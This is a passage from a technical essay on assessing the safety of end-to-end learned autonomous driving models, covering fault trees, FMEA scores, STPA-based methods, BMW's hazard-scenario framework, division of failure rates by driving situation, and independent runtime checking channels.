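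Such planners were already competitive in 2024, when *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* reported that, in open-loop tests, its planner had a collision rate of 0.43 per cent three seconds ahead, against 0.71 per cent for UniAD. *DriveZero* (2026) trained its perception network without labels for objects, lanes or depth and scored 94.8 on the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark, the same score as the human driver.

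The best controlled comparison is in Zhang, Tian and colleagues' (2026) *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They trained the same planner, TransFuser, with and without perception labels. On the second version of NAVSIM, whose score combines collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort, TransFuser scored 83.6 with labels and 82.6 without. They then trained both versions to imitate the internal features of large general-purpose vision models. The best scores were 89.3 with labels and 89.1 without. The labels mattered more when the vision model was a poor match, with lowest scores of 88.8 with labels and 86.4 without. Another planner trained without perception labels reached 92.3.

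Good driving is not evidence that a model has a separable perception part, and a model without one may still be sensitive to traffic. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that never received object boxes or the motions of other road users. Its developers covered all moving road users in the camera images of 15,364 samples and measured how much the model's internal driving intent changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average change was 0.080, compared with 0.027 when they covered equally large areas at random. Covering the road users had the larger effect in 71 per cent of samples. In the other 29 per cent, covering a random area had at least as large an effect, possibly because the traffic in those samples required no reaction.

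### What an object on the screen proves

Many end-to-end cars display the vehicles around them. Such displays can come from an auxiliary output, which developers train together with the path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review, gives the usual formula for the training error:

L = L_perception + β × L_planning

The factor β weights the driving error relative to the perception error. During training, both errors change the features that the two outputs share. The trained model may plan without the perception output, as in Wayve's 2019 system.

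Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, explain why a developer would want such an output anyway. They suggest that if Tesla's network goes straight from images to controls, it also outputs the car's surroundings mainly to help training, rather than for the display. A rare farm vehicle appears at the roadside far more often than directly in front of the car. A network that has to report every vehicle can learn from all of those sightings, while one that only has to imitate driving learns little from a vehicle that didn't affect the driver. Their account of Tesla is a competitor's guess, but the UniAD comparison shows that the training benefit is real.

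A stationary car on the screen shows that the shared features contained enough information to draw it, but not that the planner used that information. In Look's example, UniAD's planner drove into a car that UniAD had detected. Readable explanations have the same weakness. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan, and slightly altered the text that described the car's recent movement. In one case, the reasoning still stated correctly that the car should remain stopped for a red light and pedestrians, but the plan moved it forward. These are individual examples and cannot be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

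An object missing from the display is equally inconclusive, because the display may leave out detections below a confidence threshold while the planner still responds to the weak signal behind them. UniAD's bypass had this effect when the tracking module missed objects but the planned path stayed reasonable.

A model's vehicle map can become much less accurate while its collision score barely changes. In one control experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained TransFuser to imitate a network with random values, which contains no knowledge of images. The accuracy of its vehicle map, measured as the overlap between predicted and real vehicle areas, fell from 27.1 to 14.7 per cent, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell only from 97.1 to 96.8. An analyst with only the vehicle map would have expected much worse driving. Perhaps few of the test scenes depended on a vehicle missing from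 the map, but a detection rate cannot show this. The same caution applies to the perception figures that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has requested from Tesla.

An auxiliary output is stronger evidence if the manufacturer tests whether the finished network uses it to plan the path. Engineers can remove a vehicle from the output while leaving the images unchanged and, separately, cover the vehicle in the images while leaving the output unchanged. The path depends on the output if it changes only in the first test, whereas a change only in the second shows that the output is a by-product. An outside assessor needs access to the model to run these tests.

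### Internal features as a basic event

Unlike the detector, the bird's-eye-view grid in UniAD meets the condition, because all information from the cameras goes through it. But the grid consists of learned numbers, and there are no correct values to compare them with, so two people could not check whether the event "the grid is wrong" had occurred.

Engineers can train a small additional network to read vehicles from the grid and then count its errors. This makes the failure definable, but the network's reading is another auxiliary output. It shows that the grid contains information about a vehicle, but not whether the planner uses that information. An analyst can still examine internal blocks for ways they might fail, as Pitale and colleagues propose, but this identifies failure modes without giving their rates.

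### The case for dropping the interface

A perception interface makes fault tree analysis much easier, but Wayve's Erez Dagan gave Auto Express a reason to drop it. He said an interface requires engineers to decide in advance what the system should perceive, which risks "information bottlenecks" when the street contains something they did not foresee. He also argued that a system trained on unlabelled video of human driving encounters more rare events, because nobody has to label the objects first.

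Many researchers agree with the first point. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bottlenecks and compounding errors among the weaknesses of modular systems, and *UniTeD* (2026) found that joint perception and planning scored 2.8 points higher on a driving benchmark than a version with the two separated. In Look's experiment, for example, his conventional planners depended on UniAD's predicted road areas, which often omitted the branch that the route took, so the best of them left the route in turns more often than UniAD's own planner.

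But his results also count against the argument. The best conventional planner used only the readable outputs, yet it drove better than a learned planner with access to the whole grid. For standing cars, the interface had preserved the information the planner needed. An analyst also cannot tell from a gain of 2.8 points on an average score whether the discarded information would have prevented any serious collisions.

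Mobileye accepts that a fixed description of the surroundings limits a system. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the limit is tolerable, citing Waymo as proof, and that a developer can add a subsystem that bypasses the description. Where this bypass belongs in the fault tree depends on what it can make the car do. If it can only make the car brake, a missed vehicle leads to a collision only when the bypass also fails, so the two failures go under an AND gate. If it can also cancel braking, its own errors need a new branch under the OR gate.

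### Mobileye's 2016 result

Mobileye's main argument for components is a mathematical one about how many examples it takes to validate a system with a very small failure probability ε. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) puts the number for an end-to-end system on the order of 1/ε, because with far fewer examples a tester would probably see no failure even if the true failure rate were twice ε.

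A system of components can need far fewer. Suppose that an accident requires T separate events to occur together, for example that a vehicle is in a dangerous position, that the camera misses it and that the radar misses it. If each event is at most c times as likely once the earlier ones have happened, then

P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(event 1) × P(event 2) × … × P(event T)

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 16 million examples without any of the three events would support this bound with 95 per cent confidence. Validating it directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

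The saving rests on several assumptions:

- Each kind of accident requires a combination of events, and testers can observe each event separately.
- The events are nearly independent, so that c is close to 1.
- The detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than a vehicle anywhere else.
- When every component works, the probability that the system still fails is close to zero.

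Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend the assumption about dangerous positions by arguing that vehicles in those positions are close, and so easier to detect, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the roadside than directly ahead. This is plausible for normal traffic but weaker for vehicles stationary in a lane, some of which are there because something has gone wrong. Overturned lorries are rare, but they make up a larger share of the vehicles stopped in a lane than of those parked beside the road. If the detector were 50 times as likely to miss vehicles in dangerous positions as ordinary ones, the true risk could be 50 times the calculated risk, and tests on ordinary vehicles would not reveal the difference.

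The analyst also needs evidence that the events are nearly independent, and Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation suggests that collecting it may take as much data as the method saves. The last assumption is, in effect, that the fault tree has no missing branches. The paper's example of a remaining failure is an exploding tyre. A planner driving into a vehicle included in its input would also be a remaining failure, unless the analyst gives planning its own branch.

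Defenders of end-to-end training can accept the theorem and dispute its relevance. The theorem concerns how much evidence a claim requires, and a modular car that misses more vehicles is still more dangerous than an end-to-end car that misses fewer. They can also point to the size of their fleets. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz answer this with an example in which 1,000 rare situations each cause a failure once in a billion hours. To go from one failure per million hours to one per 10 million, developers must find and fix 900 of them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years with a million cars each driving an hour a day. It would take a little over six, because each repair makes the next failure rarer. A fleet of five million cars would need about 15 months. As they acknowledge, nobody knows the real distribution of rare situations.

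### Control over individual errors

Mobileye also objects that end-to-end systems are hard to repair. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (2023), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua demand that engineers be able to fix a reproducible mistake at once without making the system worse elsewhere, and they call end-to-end systems "an engineering nightmare" in this respect. Retraining a single large network to correct one error can change its behaviour anywhere. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) again argues for developing perception, planning and control independently, with the safety rules written down instead of learned.

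The objection also applies in part to modular systems, since a retrained detector can lose vehicles that it used to find. An interface lets engineers see this loss in the perception records before the car drives, though it does not prevent it. Tesla's counterargument, given by Ashok Elluswamy, is that nobody can write down all the judgements that driving requires. Mobileye answers that the rules are still there, in the code that selects the training data. For example, Tesla had to remove rolling stops at stop signs from its training data so that the network would not copy them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that mistakes in such data-selection code may be harder to find than mistakes in driving code. These mistakes are systematic faults, and they have no obvious place in a fault tree because they affect the whole model at once.

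Waymo has taken a position between the two. When asked in autumn 2025 whether the company had moved to end-to-end driving, a spokesperson said that "to guarantee safety and performance at scale, pure E2E models aren't enough", according to *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* in the newsletter junkoyoshidaparis. Waymo says it combines the efficiency of end-to-end learning with an explicit understanding of the scene. The statement came without data, so its only support is the company's experience. Waymo's design also fails the strict form of the bypass condition because of its vision-language model, but an analyst can make the conservative assumption that each relevant miss leads to a wrong path.

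Bosch also wants to keep perception, fusion and planning as separate blocks. Its technology chief, Mathias Pillin, told a conference in Vienna that developers can still train the blocks together, and that the interfaces between them adapt during training. This adaptation complicates a fault tree because, if training can change what the numbers at an interface mean, engineers have to redefine a perception failure and remeasure its rate for each new version. When someone in the audience asked how interpretable the interface was, Pillin gave no clear answer.

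## Dividing the learned model's branch of the tree

None of the end-to-end designs examined so far has a part that meets all four conditions for being assigned a failure rate. The analyst still needs to replace the events "perception misses the vehicle" and "planning does not brake" in the tree. The analyst can keep the whole model as one basic event, or divide it by internal block or by driving situation.

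### The hardware branches

Most of the hardware part of an earlier tree remains valid whichever option the analyst takes. BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which the company used to develop its Personal Pilot L3, replaces fault trees in much of the analysis but keeps them for hardware. Engineers take component failure rates from databases and experience, combine them in a fault tree or a comparable model, and check the result against the limit in ISO 26262.

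The failure rates carry over if the new car uses the same parts, but the consequences of some faults have to be established again:

| Hardware fault | Failure rate | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes or steering fail | As before | As before |
| Power supply fails | As before | As before |
| Driving computer stops | As before | As before |
| Memory error alters one of the model's numbers | As before | Needs new tests |
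| Camera goes dark or freezes | As before | Needs new tests |

In a modular car, engineers can work out from the design which objects disappear from the perception records when the front camera goes dark. A learned model's response to a black image depends on its training, so engineers have to blank out the camera and see what path the model proposes. Until then, they can count every such fault as a collision, as the running example does with its hardware rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

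Conventional code also remains around the model, for example to turn the path into brake commands. Its faults are systematic, so it has no failure rate in either the old tree or the new one.

### The model as one basic event

The running example allows 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. Hardware takes up 10⁻⁸ of that, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ for the model. If a demand, here an encounter with a stationary vehicle, occurs once every 100 hours, the model may fail on at most 9 × 10⁻⁶ of demands, or about one in 111,000.

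The event needs a definition that an assessor can apply by observing the car, without access to the model, such as "all hardware works, a stationary vehicle is in the lane, and the model's path neither stops the car in time nor takes it safely around". This covers both a vehicle that the model failed to register and one that it registered but drove into anyway. The analyst does not have to know which happened, so hidden bypasses inside the model do not matter.

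A tree with one event for the model can still show how model failures combine with hardware faults or with a driver's failure to intervene. But it gives engineers little help in reducing the model's failure rate. If the model fails 12 times per million demands against a limit of 9, they know the rate is too high, but the tree doesn't show them what to change.

The single figure is also an average over the roads and weather in which it was measured. A model that fails 9 times per million demands overall might fail 1,000 times per million on wet roads at night. A customer who often drives in those conditions would face a much higher risk than the tree predicts.

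### HySAFE-AI and the blocks inside the model

HySAFE-AI, the method that Pitale and colleagues developed at Nvidia, divides the model by internal block. They make three objections to using classical safety analysis unchanged:

- Classical methods work with separate components and distinct failure states. A network's internal values vary continuously, so a failure inside it appears as a statistical deviation.
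- Fault trees need causes and effects that an analyst can trace. Millions of parameters interact in a network, and there is no clear causal chain.
- Classical methods assume stable behaviour, while a model's behaviour changes with the sequence of its inputs and with its surroundings.

The first two objections are sound for events inside the model. They are weaker for events at its output, where the car either hits the stationary vehicle or does not. The dependence on surroundings is a reason to give the model different failure rates in different surroundings, which an analyst can do without examining its internals.

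The objection about causal chains also applies to HySAFE-AI itself, which adds failure paths through the model's blocks to the fault tree. Pitale and colleagues say this requires "architectural transparency", meaning that analysts can see enough of the design to tell how failures spread. In practice, only the manufacturer and anyone it shares the design with can use the method.

The reference architecture combines two published research models, GAIA-2 and GenAD, to provide a design detailed enough to analyse. An encoder compresses the images from several cameras. A diffusion model, which starts from noisy numbers and removes the noise step by step, predicts how the scene will continue. Its main network, a U-Net, extracts features across space and time, and a denoiser produces the denoised result. A decoder turns this into realistic video. A small planner reads features from the encoder or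 the U-Net and outputs a path of, for example, six points. A text input supplies commands.

This choice of models limits what the analysis can show about cars on the road. GAIA-2 comes from Wayve, but it generates driving scenes and is not the AI Driver. In the reference architecture, the planner takes its features from a point before the decoder, so a decoder error can corrupt the video without changing the path. For example, one listed failure is a non-existent pedestrian in the predicted images, but the car will not react to it if the planner's features contain no such pedestrian. As evidence, the predicted video therefore has the same weakness as any other auxiliary output.

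### Testing the failure scores

Pitale and colleagues first carry out a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). An FMEA runs in the opposite direction to a fault tree, from the failure of a part to its consequences. They link each failure to a standard FMEA keyword, such as "incorrect value" or "missing value", then to a general type of AI failure, such as hallucination, and finally to its effect on the road. Experts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number:

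| Part | Failure on the road | Severity × occurrence × detection | After countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser with rounded activations | Imaginary obstacles | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Attention over time | Wrong prediction of others' motion in bad weather | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Outdated training data | New road users, such as e-scooters, unknown | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | 54 |
| Denoiser | Imaginary obstacles or pedestrians | 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 | 54 |
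| U-Net with rounded weights | Road boundaries missed in unusual light | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 50 |
| Planner | Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 50 |
| Text input | Commands misunderstood | 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 | 50 |
| Corrupted training data | Systematic prediction errors | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 | 40 |

"Rounded" refers to quantisation, in which developers store a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on the limited computer in a car.

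An analyst cannot enter these scores in a fault tree. They come from expert judgement, and the paper has no scale for converting an occurrence score of 7 into failures per hour or per demand. Multiplying the scores does not produce a rate either, and a product of 252 does not mean three times the risk of a product of 84.

The fourfold fall in the risk score, from 252 to 63, comes entirely from the detection score, which drops from 4 to 1. Severity stays at 9 and occurrence at 7. All eight rows improve in the same way, and each ends at the best possible detection score. This is odd because some of the countermeasures should lower the occurrence score. Training the U-Net with rounded numbers from the start should make it miss fewer road boundaries, and fresh training data should make unknown road users rarer.

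The rows also overlap. Four of the eight failures can be caused by a mismatch between the training data and what the car encounters on the road, so an unfamiliar vehicle in a snowstorm could trigger several of them at once. No one has measured the rates of these failures, but adding them at an OR gate could count the same collision more than once.

The ranking is not much help for the running example, in which the car drives into a stationary vehicle. The top row covers imaginary obstacles, which make a car brake unnecessarily. The closest match is probably the fifth-ranked failure, that of the U-Net with rounded weights, whose listed effect is that the model misses or misclassifies critical features.

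Pitale and colleagues then draw part of a fault tree for the reference architecture. In the version without countermeasures, some perception and planning failures are enough on their own to cause an unsafe outcome. The second version adds runtime checks on the proposed path. These failures then cause an unsafe outcome only in combination with at least one other failure, because a check must also miss the bad path. Neither tree includes probabilities, so they don't show how much the checks reduce risk. That depends on how often the checks fail and whether they fail in the same situations as the model.

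HySAFE-AI is more useful as a checklist. For example, an engineer who reads its rows on rounding will want to test the version of the model that runs in the car, since the full-precision version may behave differently. Pitale and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive and leave a comprehensive analysis to future work.

### UniSTPA and failures that begin before the drive

Some causes on that list, such as outdated training data, are not events during a drive. UniSTPA, by Kou and colleagues, deals with such causes more systematically. It builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats a system as a control loop of commands and feedback. For each command, the analyst considers whether danger arises if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. An ordinary STPA covers the car in operation, while UniSTPA applies the same procedure to choosing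 training scenes, preparing data, training, verification and deployment.

Kou and colleagues tried the method on a motorway function that drives without constant supervision and uses a jointly trained modular system. They list 14 unsafe control actions as examples, and 11 of these occur before the car is in service. One is that training leaves the perception module poor at detecting small obstacles such as debris or lost cargo. They identify three possible causes: too few examples in the motorway data, careless labelling of small objects, and a network that is bad at extracting their features. They therefore require a dedicated dataset with its own labelling standard and a network that processes images at several scales.

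In another example, developers may train the model to put so much weight on efficient cruising that it merges less safely at slip roads, even though no part is faulty and every module does what its training rewarded. A verification tool may also miss conflicts between paths in dense traffic because its test scenarios include too little dense traffic.

Kou and colleagues conclude that a conventional STPA would have missed most of these problems. This follows from the narrower scope of conventional STPA, but they report no trial in which separate teams analysed the same system with each method, and no comparison with accidents or test results. They leave numerical methods to future work.

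The method covers only end-to-end systems with named modules, but just three of the 14 examples concern the training of a particular module. Most of the others could also arise with a monolithic model, so much of the analysis should apply to such models too.

An analyst cannot simply add these findings to a fault tree as basic events, because a gap in the training data has no rate of occurrence per encounter. It is present from the day the model is trained and raises the failure rate wherever the missing scenes matter. In one of the 14 examples, the training scenes lack the sharp contrast at tunnel entrances and exits. The analyst can make tunnel entrances a separate situation in the tree and measure how often the model fails there.

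### Dividing by driving situation

An analyst who cannot see into the model can still sort its failures by what was happening on the road. Suppose that 90 per cent of encounters with a stationary vehicle take place in daylight without glare, 8 per cent at night, and 2 per cent with glare on the cameras. With invented failure rates, the model's branch looks like this:

| Situation | Share of demands | Failures per demand in this situation | Contribution per demand | Share of the model's risk |
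|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 27% |
| Night | 8% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 12% |
| Glare | 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 61% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |

In the tree, each row is an AND gate that joins two events, for example "the demand occurs in glare" and "the model fails, given glare". Multiplying their probabilities does not assume independence, because the analyst has measured the failure rate within that situation. An OR gate adds the rows' probabilities, and the sum is exact if every demand belongs to exactly one row.

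The total of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ is below the limit of 9 × 10⁻⁶. Including the hardware, the collision rate is 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the target of 10 × 10⁻⁸.

Glare accounts for one encounter in 50 but 61 per cent of the model's risk. Halving the failure rate in glare would reduce the total to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, while halving it in daylight, where the car meets most stationary vehicles, would reduce it only to 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers could not make this comparison with the single-event tree.

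The manufacturer could also decide that the car must not drive itself in glare. The failure rate over the remaining demands would then be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. This restriction requires a device that recognises glare, and the device can fail too. If it misses one glare encounter in ten, and the model fails in those as often as in any other glare, the rate is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

Because the shares are separate from the failure rates, the analyst can recalculate the tree for another region. If the share of night driving stayed the same and glare replaced some of the daylight, the model would exceed its limit once glare reached about 3.2 per cent of demands. A manufacturer that moved the car from a cloudy country to a sunny one could therefore exceed the limit without changing the software.

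With this division, engineers know which encounters to look for, but it does not by itself reduce the amount of test driving needed. Showing that the model fails at most twice per million demands in daylight takes more encounters than showing that it fails at most nine times per million overall.

### Dividing by unsafe output

The analyst can split each situation further by what the car did wrong, and STPA's four categories work well for this. When a stationary vehicle is ahead, the model might fail to brake, brake too weakly, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. The analyst can observe all four without looking inside the model.

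Suppose that the 200 failures per million demands in glare consist of 120 in which the car does not brake, 20 in which it brakes too weakly, 40 in which it brakes late and 20 in which it releases the brakes too early. A rule that prevents the car from releasing the brakes while it is still approaching an obstacle could remove at most a tenth of these failures. The split also matters for injuries, since a car that brakes late usually hits the obstacle more slowly than one that never brakes.

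Braking for an obstacle that does not exist belongs in a separate tree, whose top event is a collision from behind. The two trees are connected because engineers can often make a model miss fewer stationary vehicles by making it quicker to brake, but it will then probably brake more often when nothing is there. The BMW framework warns about this trade-off and recommends weighing the risks of several scenarios together.

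### BMW's hazard scenarios

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* develops division by situation further. Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The framework starts from hazard scenarios, traffic situations in which a particular behaviour of the car could cause harm. At this stage, the engineers deliberately ignore the cause of the behaviour, so a failure to brake counts the same whether a sensor, a programming error or a learned model is responsible.

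For scenarios that come and go quickly, the rate of injuries is

λ_injury = λ_scenario × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

where λ_scenario is the number of such scenarios per hour, and each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened.

One of the framework's examples resembles the stationary vehicle in the lane. A car has stopped between two lanes, the vehicle in front steers around it, and the automated car has to react. Under the framework's assumptions, this happens once in 50 hours, a collision is certain if the automated car does nothing, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause 2 × 10⁻³ fatal accidents per hour. To stay within an allowance of 10⁻⁹ per hour for this scenario, the automated car may fail to react in at most one encounter in 2 million. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe the real product.

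Some scenarios are rare enough to accept. The engineers estimate that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and one such accident in ten causes a severe injury, the rate is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. They include this risk in the total and require no special behaviour. If a scenario is too dangerous, they can exclude it from the conditions of use, which is usually the most effective way to reduce risk, according to the framework. For example, the framework's traffic-jam system does not operate in rain or at construction sites.

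### From yes-or-no events to Bayesian networks

For the detailed analysis, the framework replaces most fault trees with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities joined by arrows. Each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. The main advantage over a fault tree is that these quantities need not be yes-or-no events. A fault tree that includes the event "the sensor detects the vehicle too late" needs a cut-off distance, and any detection at a shorter distance counts as a complete failure. In the network, the detection distance can take any value, and a slightly late detection leads to a slow collision or none at all.

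The network also shows when one circumstance affects several things. Rain, for example, makes obstacles harder to detect and lengthens the braking distance. Suppose it rains in 10 per cent of encounters, the chance of late detection is 1 in 1,000 in rain and 1 in 100,000 otherwise, and the chance of poor braking is 1 in 100 in rain and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. Multiplying the two overall averages gives about 1.2 joint failures in 10 million encounters. Calculating rain and dry weather separately gives about 10, more than eight times as many. The framework therefore splits the data by any common cause the engineers can identify, and an analyst can do the same in a fault tree by giving rain its own branch.

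To calculate the risk of the partly blocked lane, the engineers draw 100,000 random cases from the network. Each case has a speed, a position and angle for the stopped vehicle, a detection distance for each sensor and a braking error. A simple physical model then calculates the speed of any collision. The result in the example is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour. Human drivers in the same example cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the risk from this scenario alone is about seven times the allowance for the whole system.

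In the simulated cases, the car's own speed contributes most, because a faster car detects the obstacle later and needs more room to stop. More accurate brake control would hardly help. The fleet data suggest that drivers stop between lanes when the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in that lane. This is the same kind of finding as the 61 per cent for glare, and it leads to a change in driving that does not require better sensors.

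The safety case for BMW's system, which is not end-to-end, relies on separate radar, camera and lidar channels, and the network has a detection distance for each. The outer part of the calculation, from scenario frequency to probability of injury, does not depend on this structure, so an analyst can use it for a monolithic model. Inside the network, the analyst would have to replace the three detection distances with something observable from outside the model, such as the distance at which the car starts to brake. The analyst could then no longer test three channels separately against modest targets, and would have to show the full one in 2 million for the model as a whole.

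### Choosing the situations

The conditions that matter to a model may be less obvious than daylight, night or glare. The BMW framework illustrates this with simulated data on how rain, the car's own speed, and a stopped vehicle's sideways position and angle affect a sensor's detection distance. In one plan, engineers change one factor at a time over 100 tests and find that position and speed matter. In the other, they test all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for 96 tests, and find that the angle matters too. In the formula behind the data, the angle has no effect at low speed and a strong effect at high speed, so the one-at-a-time plan could not reveal it.

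Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 classes, many of which will contain no recorded encounters. The framework relies on the observation that a few factors usually dominate, and uses experiments to find them. This is reasonable for a detection distance that changes smoothly, but less certain for a large learned model, which may react to details no engineer thought to test.

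Classes can also overlap. Oncoming headlights may dazzle the cameras at night, so the encounter fits both "night" and "glare". The risk is overstated if the encounter is counted in both classes and understated if it is left out of both. The analyst can avoid these errors by checking the classes in a fixed order, for example by assigning an encounter to glare whenever there is glare and only then considering the time of day. The assignment has to be based on information such as the position of the sun or the recorded images, because defining a class as "encounters that are difficult for the model" would be circular.

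### Rates that vary within a class

Even a clearly defined class contains easier and harder encounters. The glare rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ might come from mild glare in 90 per cent of cases, with a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and severe glare in the other 10 per cent, with a failure rate of 1.82 × 10⁻³. If only 2 per cent of the glare encounters in the test data are severe, engineers will measure a rate of about 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ and conclude that glare contributes 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to the total, when it contributes 4 × 10⁻⁶.

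A change in use can also cause the error. If customers mostly commute towards the rising and setting sun, and a fifth of their glare encounters are severe, the model's total rises to about 10.2 × 10⁻⁶ and exceeds its limit. Glare's share in the table would still be 2 per cent.

The analyst can split the class again or apply the failure rate of its worst part to the whole class. Using the severe rate for all glare would be safe but very pessimistic, raising glare's contribution from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 36 × 10⁻⁶. BMW's framework allows both and recommends replacing only the cautious assumptions that have a large effect on the result.

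### Situations missing from the list

The total in the table covers only the situations someone thought to include. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems*). The standard's goal is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, but the rows of a fault tree can describe only known scenarios.

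A small gap in what the three classes cover is enough to invalidate the result. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves something outside them, such as an overturned lorry whose underside faces the cameras, and the model fails in one in 100 of these encounters. These failures add 10 × 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate, which is more than the limit for the whole model.

An analyst can add a row called "everything else", but must give it a share of demands and a failure rate, like any other row. The three known classes leave 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the limit. If the analyst cautiously assumes that the model always fails in unlisted situations, they can make up at most 2.4 in a million demands. Listing situations, however carefully, cannot prove that the unlisted ones are this rare, and according to the BMW framework, no one can claim that any known method of identifying hazards is complete.

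Under the framework, the manufacturer keeps looking for missing classes after the car goes on sale. In the framework's example, a team examines every fallback stop across the customer fleet. A fallback stop is a controlled stop that the car makes when the driver does not take over on request or the system cannot safely continue. The manufacturer switches the function off on stretches of road where incidents cluster. This monitoring can reveal a class that the engineers left out, but only after customers' cars have encountered it.

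## Adding an independent checking channel and counting its effect

In the running example, a learned model working alone is allowed to fail in at most one in 111,000 encounters with a stationary vehicle. If a checking channel tests or overrides the path the model proposes, the model can fail more often and the system can still meet its safety target. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* says that practical end-to-end systems will probably need runtime checks of this kind, and that developers can add them without giving up end-to-end learning.

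### An AND gate outside the model

With a checking channel, a collision can occur only if the model proposes a path into the stationary vehicle and the checker fails to stop the car from following it. The fault tree joins these two events with an AND gate. Engineers can observe both by recording the proposed path and the checker's reaction, without examining the model's internals.

Suppose that the model fails on one demand in 10,000, about 11 times as often as it may on its own, and that the checker misses 1 per cent of these failures. As before, a demand comes every 100 hours and hardware contributes 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour:

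| Case | Model failures the checker misses | Collisions per hour from the model | Total with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent checker | 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Checker with shared causes | 10.9% | 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Target | | | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the row with shared causes, 10 per cent of the model's failures come from circumstances that also defeat the checker. The checker misses all of these and 1 per cent of the rest, so the fraction it misses is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, which puts the total above the target. A better checker would hardly help, because even if it caught all the failures without a shared cause, the total would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. To meet the target, engineers would have to bring the shared part below about 8 per cent or make the model fail less often.

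The tree should use the share of the model's failures that the checker also misses, which must not exceed 9 per cent here. Tests on ordinary encounters measure the checker's miss rate over all demands instead. Suppose that glare affects 2 per cent of demands but causes 60 per cent of the model's failures, and that the checker misses 30 per cent of vehicles in glare and 0.4 per cent otherwise. The checker still misses only 1 per cent over all demands, but it misses 18 per cent of the model's failures. This raises the total to 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, almost ten times the figure for independent channels.

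Measuring the share of model failures that the checker also misses takes a lot of data. If engineers could assume that the two fail independently, about 30,000 demands without a model failure would support the model's failure rate, and 300 without a miss would support the checker's miss rate. Without that assumption, they need to test the checker on actual model failures. It would have to catch 32 in a row to support, with 95 per cent confidence, a limit of 9 per cent on the share it misses. If the model fails once in 10,000 demands, it would take about 320,000 demands to produce 32 failures. Testing the model and checker as a single system would take about 333,000 demands without a collision. Gottschalk and colleagues reached a similar result for pairs of perception networks.

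Engineers can replace the model's output with a path that leads into another vehicle and see whether the checker reacts. This is a good test of the checker's logic and brakes. On ordinary roads, however, it mostly involves vehicles that the model would have handled well, so it provides little evidence about the failures that the model and checker share.

### Checkers without their own perception

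The simplest checker compares steering, braking and acceleration commands with fixed physical limits. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a lane-keeping system in which extreme steering torque could pull the car out of its lane even if the driver held the wheel firmly. A limit on steering force prevents this without any complex perception. The driver can probably correct the moderate steering errors that remain, but a driverless car has nobody to do so. A limiter also gets no credit in the running example, because driving straight into a stationary vehicle at constant speed exceeds no physical limit.

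A more elaborate checker tests the path against traffic rules and known objects. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes one built at Toyota's Woven Planet for a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving. The system was not end-to-end, since separate perception software supplied a list of objects. The checker, called a fallback layer, tested every path for physical feasibility, legality and predicted collisions. If a path failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar path from a set of safe candidates.

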